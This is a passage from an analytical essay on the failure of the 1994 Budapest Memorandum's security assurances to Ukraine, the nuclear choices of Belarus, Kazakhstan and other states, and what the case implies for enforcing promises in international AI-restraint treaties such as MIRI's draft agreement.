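The third objection, that Russia might have attacked, is conjecture. Budjeryn and Bunn expect that Russia would at least have tried to sabotage a Ukrainian programme or take control of it, and might have used force. They think it very possible that Ukraine would not be independent today. Pifer writes that war "might well have broken out" if Ukraine had kept nuclear weapons in 1994. None of them cites a Russian plan for such an attack. The Russian army was also in poor condition, as its failure in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996 showed. But Russia would have had a strong reason to act before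 Ukraine gained control of the warheads, and Ukraine would have had little Western sympathy.

Finally, Pifer argues that a Russian first strike could have destroyed most of Ukraine's weapons, while Russia would always have kept enough to devastate Ukraine. Russia had the larger force and knew where the silos were. Whether this would have made Ukraine's weapons useless depends on how many survived. If one per cent of 1,900 warheads had survived, Ukraine would have had 19, enough to destroy several cities, provided it could still launch them. No Russian leader could have been sure of destroying more than 99 per cent. But Ukraine could hardly have afforded to maintain 1,900 warheads. If it had kept a more affordable force of 50, an equally effective strike would probably have left none. Ukraine would have been most exposed while it was still building that force.

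The drawbacks of keeping the weapons are fairly well established, but we can only guess whether Russia would have started a war over them in the 1990s or whether a deterrent would have prevented the later one. Pifer accepts that such alternative histories are speculative and that many Ukrainians might now consider the drawbacks bearable. Disarming looks like a reasonable decision given what Kyiv could afford in 1994, even though it turned out badly.

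What the governments did afterwards may be a better target for criticism. At the 2019 conference that Budjeryn and Bunn summarise, Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, argued that the memorandum had given Ukraine two decades of peace, which Ukraine failed to use to reform its politics and defences. Ihor Smeshko, Ukraine's first military attaché in Washington, faulted the United States for never finding a place for Ukraine in its strategy.

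### What Ukrainians think

Ukrainians have become much more supportive of having nuclear weapons. Hoffman cites two surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology. In mid-1994, 30 per cent of respondents favoured keeping the weapons. Between 2 and 17 December 2024, 73 per cent supported restoring them.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. In 1994 the weapons were still in Ukraine, which could exchange them for fuel, money and better relations with the West. By 2024 they were gone, and people could support restoring the arsenal as an aim without deciding what they would give up for it. The two surveys probably also drew on different populations, since by 2024 Russia occupied part of the country and millions of people had fled. The change is too large for these differences to fully explain, but it doesn't mean that 43 per cent of Ukrainians changed their answer to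 one question.

Another poll shows that support for nuclear weapons depends heavily on the question. Info Sapiens polled Ukrainians for the New Europe Center, a Kyiv think tank, between 15 and 27 November 2024. Asked for the best security guarantee, 31.3 per cent chose "development of nuclear weapons" and 29.3 per cent chose "gradual accession to NATO". Hoffman calls this a direct repudiation of the 1994 bargain. But a two-point lead is within the usual margin of error, so the two options were effectively tied. The word "gradual" may also have put off people who wanted to join NATO at once. Most Ukrainians seem to like the idea of having nuclear weapons, but fewer than a third chose them as the best protection.

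Ukraine's government has mostly asked for allies. In December 2024, on the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, the foreign ministry called it "a monument to short-sightedness in strategic security decision-making" and said it would accept no substitute for full NATO membership. Ukraine has also signed twenty-eight bilateral security agreements. In the one with Lithuania, the two countries state that no such agreement can be an alternative to joining NATO.

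On 5 December 2026, a day when Russia fired ballistic missiles at Kyiv, the ministry again called the memorandum a painful lesson. It said a verdict in The Hague would be the best proof that the world had learned that lesson, Ukrinform reports. According to the fuller text in Irta-Fax, it also rejected debates about the memorandum's legal nature as an excuse for inaction. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, wrote that Ukraine had exchanged its arsenal for "naive fables" about respect for its borders, and that any security arrangement must be backed by force capable of stopping an aggressor, the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN reports. He expects that force to come from Ukraine's army, intelligence services and arms industry, and doesn't mention acquiring nuclear weapons.

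Clinton's message the same day, published in The New Voice of Ukraine, was about what the other signatories owe Ukraine. His earlier regret about his part in the disarmament has some moral weight, but it is not evidence of what would have happened if Ukraine had refused to disarm.

### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same promises as Ukraine on the same day, and neither has been invaded. Hoffman argues that the memorandum nevertheless failed all three states, because its model of assurances without enforcement cannot protect anyone.

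Belarus let Russia use its territory for the 2022 invasion. About 30,000 Russian troops arrived for exercises that February and then advanced from Belarus towards Kyiv. Three days into the invasion, Belarus held a referendum that removed the constitution's description of the country as a nuclear-free zone and a neutral state. In June 2023 Putin said the first Russian tactical warheads had arrived in Belarus.

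Belarus's growing dependence on Moscow explains its decision to host Russian nuclear weapons better than the Budapest Memorandum does. When the defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, signed the agreement to store the weapons in May 2023, he blamed the "non-fulfillment of the security guarantees given to Belarus in the Budapest Memorandum." The military doctrine of April 2024 gives the same reason. The complaint is about the West, which imposed sanctions after the disputed presidential election of August 2020. But even if the sanctions broke the promise not to use economic coercion, hosting Russian warheads does nothing to lift them. Belarus had dropped its nuclear-free status fifteen months before Khrenin signed the agreement, while Russian troops were attacking Ukraine from its territory.

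Kazakhstan has kept its distance from the war without challenging Russia directly. In June 2022 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sitting beside Putin at a forum in St Petersburg, refused to recognise the "quasi-state entities" in Donetsk and Luhansk. Within a day Konstantin Zatulin, a senior member of the Russian parliament, said that without friendship "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine," and referred to Kazakhstan's roughly three million ethnic Russians. Kazakhstan shares a 7,644-kilometre border with Russia and sends about 80 per cent of its oil exports through a pipeline that crosses Russian territory. Russia has disrupted the pipeline several times since 2022. Kazakhstan's government has never officially accused Russia of violating the memorandum. In June 2025 it awarded nuclear power projects to a Russian company and a Chinese one.

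Of these three histories, only Ukraine's is clearly a failure, though Hoffman treats each as one. No signatory attacked Belarus. The memorandum never promised that Belarus would stay neutral or keep Russian weapons out, and the Belarusian government chose to take them. Russia has so far respected Kazakhstan's border, as the memorandum promised. Tokayev may well be right to rely on careful diplomacy rather than the assurance, but the assurance may have had a small effect or none, and Kazakhstan's caution doesn't show which.

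The three cases also have too much in common to support a general conclusion about assurances, since they share the same text, date and dangerous neighbour. A better test would compare states that had assurances with similar states that had none. Russia invaded Georgia, which had no such memorandum, in 2008, and it has not invaded the Baltic states, which are in NATO. This fits the view that alliances protect Russia's neighbours and that assurances make little difference, but there are few cases, and they differ in many other ways. Ukraine's case does show that an assurance without enforcement can fail completely when the state that gave it decides to attack.

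Hoffman recommends that the United States sign no more rollback agreements without a commitment equivalent to Article 5 of NATO's treaty or a timetable for joining an alliance. Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, though each member decides what help to send. He concedes that the Senate would be hard to persuade. His rule would have ended the 1994 talks. Ukraine would have kept the warheads but received no reactor fuel or money for dismantling, and it would have had no clear way to pay for a deterrent.

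### Other states' nuclear choices

The NPT's three depositary states gave Ukraine its assurances in connection with its joining the treaty. Budjeryn and Andreas Umland therefore argue in *Damage Control* (2021) that Russia's breach undermined the rationale of the whole non-proliferation regime. Pifer warned in 2019 that states might demand much firmer commitments before they disarmed. Both are reasonable predictions about how governments will think, but it is harder to establish whether any government has acted differently because of the breach.

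Most of Hoffman's evidence consists of statements and polls:

- **North Korea.** Kim Jong Un declared in September 2022 that his country's nuclear status was irreversible. But North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, eight years before Russia seized Crimea.
- **South Korea.** More than 70 per cent of the public supports an independent arsenal. South Koreans have a nuclear-armed enemy across their border, so they have a reason for this view that has nothing to do with Ukraine.
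- **Japan.** Shinzo Abe raised the idea of sharing American nuclear weapons within days of the 2022 invasion. The timing suggests a real link, but Abe was no longer prime minister.
- **Saudi Arabia.** Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has vowed to match an Iranian bomb, which is a response to Iran.

Hoffman acknowledges that the breach only adds to fears these countries already had. He also quotes Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects Iran and North Korea to feel vindicated in refusing concessions. They may, but both were resisting pressure to disarm long before 2014.

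Belarus's decision to accept Russian weapons is the only actual decision among these examples, and the memorandum looks more like a pretext for it than a cause. A decision to stay just short of a bomb, or to reject a disarmament offer, would be hard to see from outside, so the breach may have had effects that nobody can yet measure.

Hoffman also lists Libya and Iraq as states that disarmed and then suffered for it. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died in the uprising of 2011, which Western forces supported. These examples probably influence leaders as much as Ukraine's does. But the list leaves out South Africa, which dismantled finished weapons and has not been invaded. South Africa had no powerful neighbour with a claim on its territory, which suggests that the safety of disarming depends heavily on a state's neighbours.

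### The talks on guarantees for Ukraine

The memorandum's failure now affects what Ukraine will accept in a peace deal. On 19 November 2026, Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and one of his two envoys, said Russia was "comfortable" with security guarantees like NATO's (Arab News, *Kushner says he believes Russia is 'comfortable' with NATO-like security guarantees*, 2026). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, answered that any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine was unacceptable (DeCamp, *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine*, 2026).

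The American idea would go further than the 1994 assurances because, Kushner says, any guarantee would go before Congress. The Bush and Clinton administrations both avoided a treaty that needed the Senate's approval. Approval by Congress would make it harder for a later president to dismiss the promise as one man's policy. But Kushner also wants a guarantee that is unlikely to be used, and Kyiv had not seen any written commitment by 23 November, according to Zoria (2026), in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*.

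The main dispute is over troops. The Ukrainian magazine Focus reports that Zelenskyy wants foreign forces in Ukraine, and analysts there warn of a second Budapest Memorandum. The United States has ruled out sending soldiers or opening bases. The Serbian newspaper Politika reports that European countries are considering a multinational force, which Moscow rejects. The Americans also ruled out troops in 1994 and left open what they would do instead.

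On 20 November, Trump declined to specify the American guarantees before there was a peace agreement, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reports. If Ukraine accepted that, it would again make its concessions before learning what it would receive for them. In the 1990s, it could at least hold back warheads while it waited for reactor fuel.

There has since been some progress on security guarantees. On 30 November, Zelenskyy discussed "concrete options" with General Alexus Grynkewich, the commander of US forces in Europe, in Kyiv. He said it was the first such conversation with specific content that both the American and European sides confirmed (New Vision, 2026, *Zelensky discusses 'concrete' security guarantees with top NATO commander*). He also wants to tie the guarantees to reconstruction money (Curran, 2026, *Jared Kushner blasted for taking nearly 2 years to brief senate*).

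The next day Kushner and his fellow envoy, Steve Witkoff, briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the talks for the first time. Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January (Global Rift, *Congress Gets Its First Real Look at Trump's Ukraine Deal*, 2026). The administration is reportedly pressing Kyiv to settle by January because it fears the new Congress will increase support for Ukraine (UNN, *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement*, 2026). If that is right, Ukraine has a reason to wait, since the new Congress might also approve a stronger guarantee.

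## What does the case imply for promises in agreements to restrain AI?

Members of an AI restraint agreement could promise not to develop or use certain kinds of AI. They could also promise not to exploit members that have held back, for instance by using greater strength to coerce or attack them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan made the first kind of promise about nuclear weapons and kept it under inspection. Russia made the second kind when it promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and it broke that promise.

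The breach was easy to detect because Russia annexed Crimea openly, although it hid its part in the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The problem was enforcement. The memorandum did not specify a response to a breach, and whatever response Russia expected was not enough to stop it.

Some people already draw a lesson for AI from Budapest. One reader of Signore Galilei's *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay about the failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, commented that great powers' guarantees are worthless to a state without nuclear weapons, and that treaties need "costly signals" to back them up. The first claim goes too far, since Ukraine never had a guarantee like the one NATO members have. The second is more useful, but it depends on which burdens a state accepts and when it would have to bear them.

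### Enforcement in a draft AI agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present a complete draft treaty. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would monitor training above 10^22. Owners of any computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared site open to inspectors.

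Most of the draft is about verification. Inspectors would track chips from the factory and check what runs on them, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching secret violations "do not prevent overt violations", and they rely on enforcement for those.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, making the violator give up hardware or calling for sanctions. It would decide by consensus, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself, much as Russia vetoed the Security Council's resolution on Crimea. Article XII partly avoids this problem by letting any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence act without waiting for the council. That member would normally start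 with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and could use sabotage or air strikes as a last resort. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

This is much more than Ukraine had, because the draft names the possible responses. But members "may" act and are not required to, so a violator could still hope that nobody would.

The draft offers less to a member that fears exploitation. A state acting under Article XII may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change. However, MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles contains no duty to defend a member under attack. Article XII could even make a weak member's position worse, because it extends self-defence to pre-emptive strikes. Putin claimed self-defence when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. If the United States or China abused Article XII, a council on which it had a veto would review its action.

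### When a promise holds

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the promise not to exploit. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. A rival that feared this threat might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that ability. To convince its rivals, the United States would need to make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because the promiser will later have reason to keep it or be unable to break it.

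Spending a large sum now would not show a government's goodwill, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it too. It has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is strong enough to dominate. Patell and Guest consider "tying hands" more promising, which means arranging to suffer a penalty only if one breaks the promise. In their model, this works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Even an aggressive government will then keep its word, so rivals don't need to know what kind of government they are dealing with.

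The cost in that model is certain. In practice, other states may not respond, so a simple version of the rule is that a promise holds if the gain from breaking it is less than the chance of a response multiplied by its cost. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Gain from breaking the promise | Chance of a response | Cost of the response | Expected cost | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
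| 100 | 50% | 120 | 60 | No |
| 100 | 90% | 150 | 135 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 90% | 150 | 135 | No |

Other states respond to a breach only if they detect it and then decide to act. If they are sure to detect it but only 50 per cent likely to act, more inspectors will make no difference. This was roughly Ukraine's situation. Making a response more likely can also do more than making it harsher. In the first row, raising the chance of a response to 90 per cent would bring the expected penalty to 108, just enough to make the promise hold. Raising only the penalty, to 150, would bring the expected penalty to 75, which is too little.

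Deterrence depends on the response a government expects before it acts. The United States gave Ukraine a great deal of aid after the 2022 invasion, but the memorandum had given Russia no reason to expect that.

The third row illustrates what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter a state today may not deter it once AI has made it much stronger. The state would have more to gain from breaking its promise, and other states might have lost the means to punish it. A fine that seems enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. If the gain were 1,000 and the chance of a response were 90 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 1,111 to deter the state.

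Their type shift problem is that a government's aims can change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. In their model, a rival accepts this risk only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the loss from fighting now divided by the loss from being exploited later. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as a war, the rival can accept a chance of up to 10 per cent. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that an aggressive government comes to power, the cumulative chance passes 10 per cent in the fourth year and reaches 46 per cent after twenty.

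Patell and Guest do not discuss Ukraine, but both problems seem to apply to Russia between 1994 and 2014. When Russia signed the memorandum, its economy and army were weak, and Ukraine could still withhold most of its warheads. Twenty years later, Russia had recovered and Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Putin had also replaced Yeltsin, in whom the negotiators had placed much of their trust. The fit is imperfect because Russia was always the stronger of the two, and some of its politicians already wanted Crimea before the memorandum.

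An AI lead could produce a much larger and faster shift in power than this. But Patell and Guest see some hope, because rivals may doubt that AI can give any country such dominance, or may expect to catch up. In that case, a promise would only have to hold for a few years, and modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

The strongest measure they consider is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes a promise very difficult or impossible to break. The United States might, for example, build AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack another country, whoever asks. Developers cannot yet make refusals that reliable. Rivals would also need to know that no secret systems lacked this limit, that the AI had not already helped invent weapons that work without the AI, and that it would not help build a successor that lacked the limit.

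When Ukraine shipped its warheads out by train, it gave Russia something close to a guarantee, because it could no longer break its promise to disarm. Russia gave Ukraine nothing similar, so Ukraine had to rely on Russia continuing to choose to keep its own promise.

### How far the analogy goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, is digital and hard to detect, and changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it does not hold, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would not work for AI and why.

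The difficulty of detecting violations counts in favour of Scher and colleagues. A government might well miss a secret training run, whereas the annexation of Crimea was obvious to everyone. An AI agreement would therefore need the enforcement that Ukraine lacked and also strong verification, which Ukraine's case gives no reason to neglect.

Another difference is that warheads can leave a country for good, while knowledge of how to build AI stays. A state that deleted its most advanced models would still have its researchers, and it could rebuild the models if others exploited its restraint. Ukraine could not have rearmed so quickly. But rivals could rebuild their models too, which makes their promise to hold back harder to trust. Rebuilding would also get easier over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each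 year. At that rate, within three years a developer could use 10^24 operations, the draft's limit, to train a model that would once have taken 27 times as many. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training.

Chips are more like warheads, since inspectors can count them and a government can hand them over. A state that gave up its chips would keep its knowledge but could not use it quickly. It would first have to find someone willing to sell it chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

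How much the memorandum's failure should worry a state depends largely on how strong that state is relative to the other parties. Ukraine accepted weak assurances under American and Russian pressure, when it was much the weaker party and its economy was in peril, as an article in Lawfare describes. The United States and China are much more evenly matched, and Finke puts the gap between their AI models at around seven months. If one broke an agreement, the other could resume its own development and would want to, which makes that threat more believable than a vague promise to help a third country. But the threat would no longer deter a violator that had secretly built up a lead too large to close.

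Middle powers, which cannot compete with either country in AI, are in a position closer to Ukraine's. Some writers on AI call it the "Vassal's Wager" to ally with a superpower and hope that it will still respect its ally's sovereignty once AI has made it dominant. Both of Patell and Guest's problems apply here, because the superpower would have to keep its promise when it is far stronger and may have a different government. Ukraine's foreign minister has said that his country now trusts "the strength of our army and weapons" rather than empty pledges, according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*. If middle powers reached the same conclusion about AI, they would want their own programmes, which would make it harder to get everyone to hold back.

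A state may have its own reasons to keep a promise to restrain AI, and this is the most hopeful difference from the Ukrainian case. Russia had no reason to fear that Crimea would destroy it, whereas a state that builds superintelligence may lose control of the system. Suppose building it gives the state a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 10,000 in a disaster. On average the state would lose 100, so it would have reason to keep its promise even if nobody responded to a breach. Other states would also be more willing to respond than they were over Ukraine, because the disaster would threaten them too.

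However, this works only if leaders believe in the danger, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the American and Chinese governments were not yet worried enough. It also does little to secure the promise not to exploit. A government that became convinced it could control a superintelligence would no longer be afraid but would still be tempted to break that promise, at the point when other states would most need protection.

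### What might make the promises stronger

One remedy is to exchange concessions in stages, as Russia and Ukraine did with reactor fuel and warheads. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could move their chips into monitored sites in matching batches, so that neither risked much at any one time. Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching their full agreement gradually, starting with a joint declaration and exchanges of information. The main drawback is delay, since AI development would continue in the early stages. Staging also cannot secure a promise not to exploit the other side, because such a promise cannot be handed over in batches, and Ukraine had no leverage left once it had given up its last warhead.

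Members could also agree in advance how to respond to a breach. The strongest version would be a promise of military help. Hoffman wants the United States to require something like it in future nuclear disarmament deals, but it would be very hard to get for AI. A more modest model is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Patell and Guest describe. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto, which had protected Russia in 2014, would therefore keep the penalty in place. Because the penalties would be automatic, a false alarm could set off serious ones, and governments would be committing themselves to sanctions that might hurt their own economies. Middle powers might accept these risks if they imposed the penalties together, because the target could then not retaliate against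 just one of them.

A more drastic option is to let states halt each other's computing. Scher and colleagues leave this out of their draft but discuss three versions in their notes. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or require chips to get regular approval from several countries to keep working. They could also move important data centres to third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if their owner withdrew from the agreement. Finke assumes that without some such arrangement, the main reason for a great power to comply would be its reputation, which Russia was willing to sacrifice for Crimea.

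The ability to halt a violator's computing would make a response quicker and more certain. It would also reduce the gain from a breach, because the violator would lose the use of the chips it needed. But each state would give a rival control over a growing part of its economy, and perhaps its armed forces, and a hacker or a hostile government could misuse that control. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. Halting the chips would also come too late if AI had already helped design weapons that did not need them.

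Placing data centres abroad might help middle powers the most. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then withhold access to the chips, as Ukraine could withhold warheads before June 1996, but it would not have to give up this leverage as the agreement went on. A dominant power might try to take the chips back by force, but the host could destroy them first.

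The terms for leaving also matter. Scher and colleagues want an agreement of unlimited length. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, after first surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and others could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. This is meant to stop a state from leaving in order to race ahead, but it makes no exception for a state that leaves because others have broken their promises to it. That state would have to disarm further, which Ukraine would never have agreed to do in 2014. A fairer rule would let a member suspend its obligations after a proven breach, though members would then argue over what counts as proof. Russia, for example, suspended its part in New START, the successor to the START treaties, by alleging American violations.

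Finke prefers a shorter agreement of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre, since members would need time to stay ahead of it. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would not allow withdrawal.

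A five-year term eases the type shift problem. With the same 3 per cent annual risk as before, the chance of an aggressive government coming to power is about 14 per cent over five years, compared with 46 per cent over twenty. But developers can prepare for a known end date, as Finke acknowledges, and a member that expected the agreement to lapse could build up its capacity in the meantime. Four months' notice would also leave the other members little time to react if one left. Scher and colleagues' longer notice therefore seems better for members that fear a race, while Finke's shorter term seems better for those that fear being trapped in the agreement.
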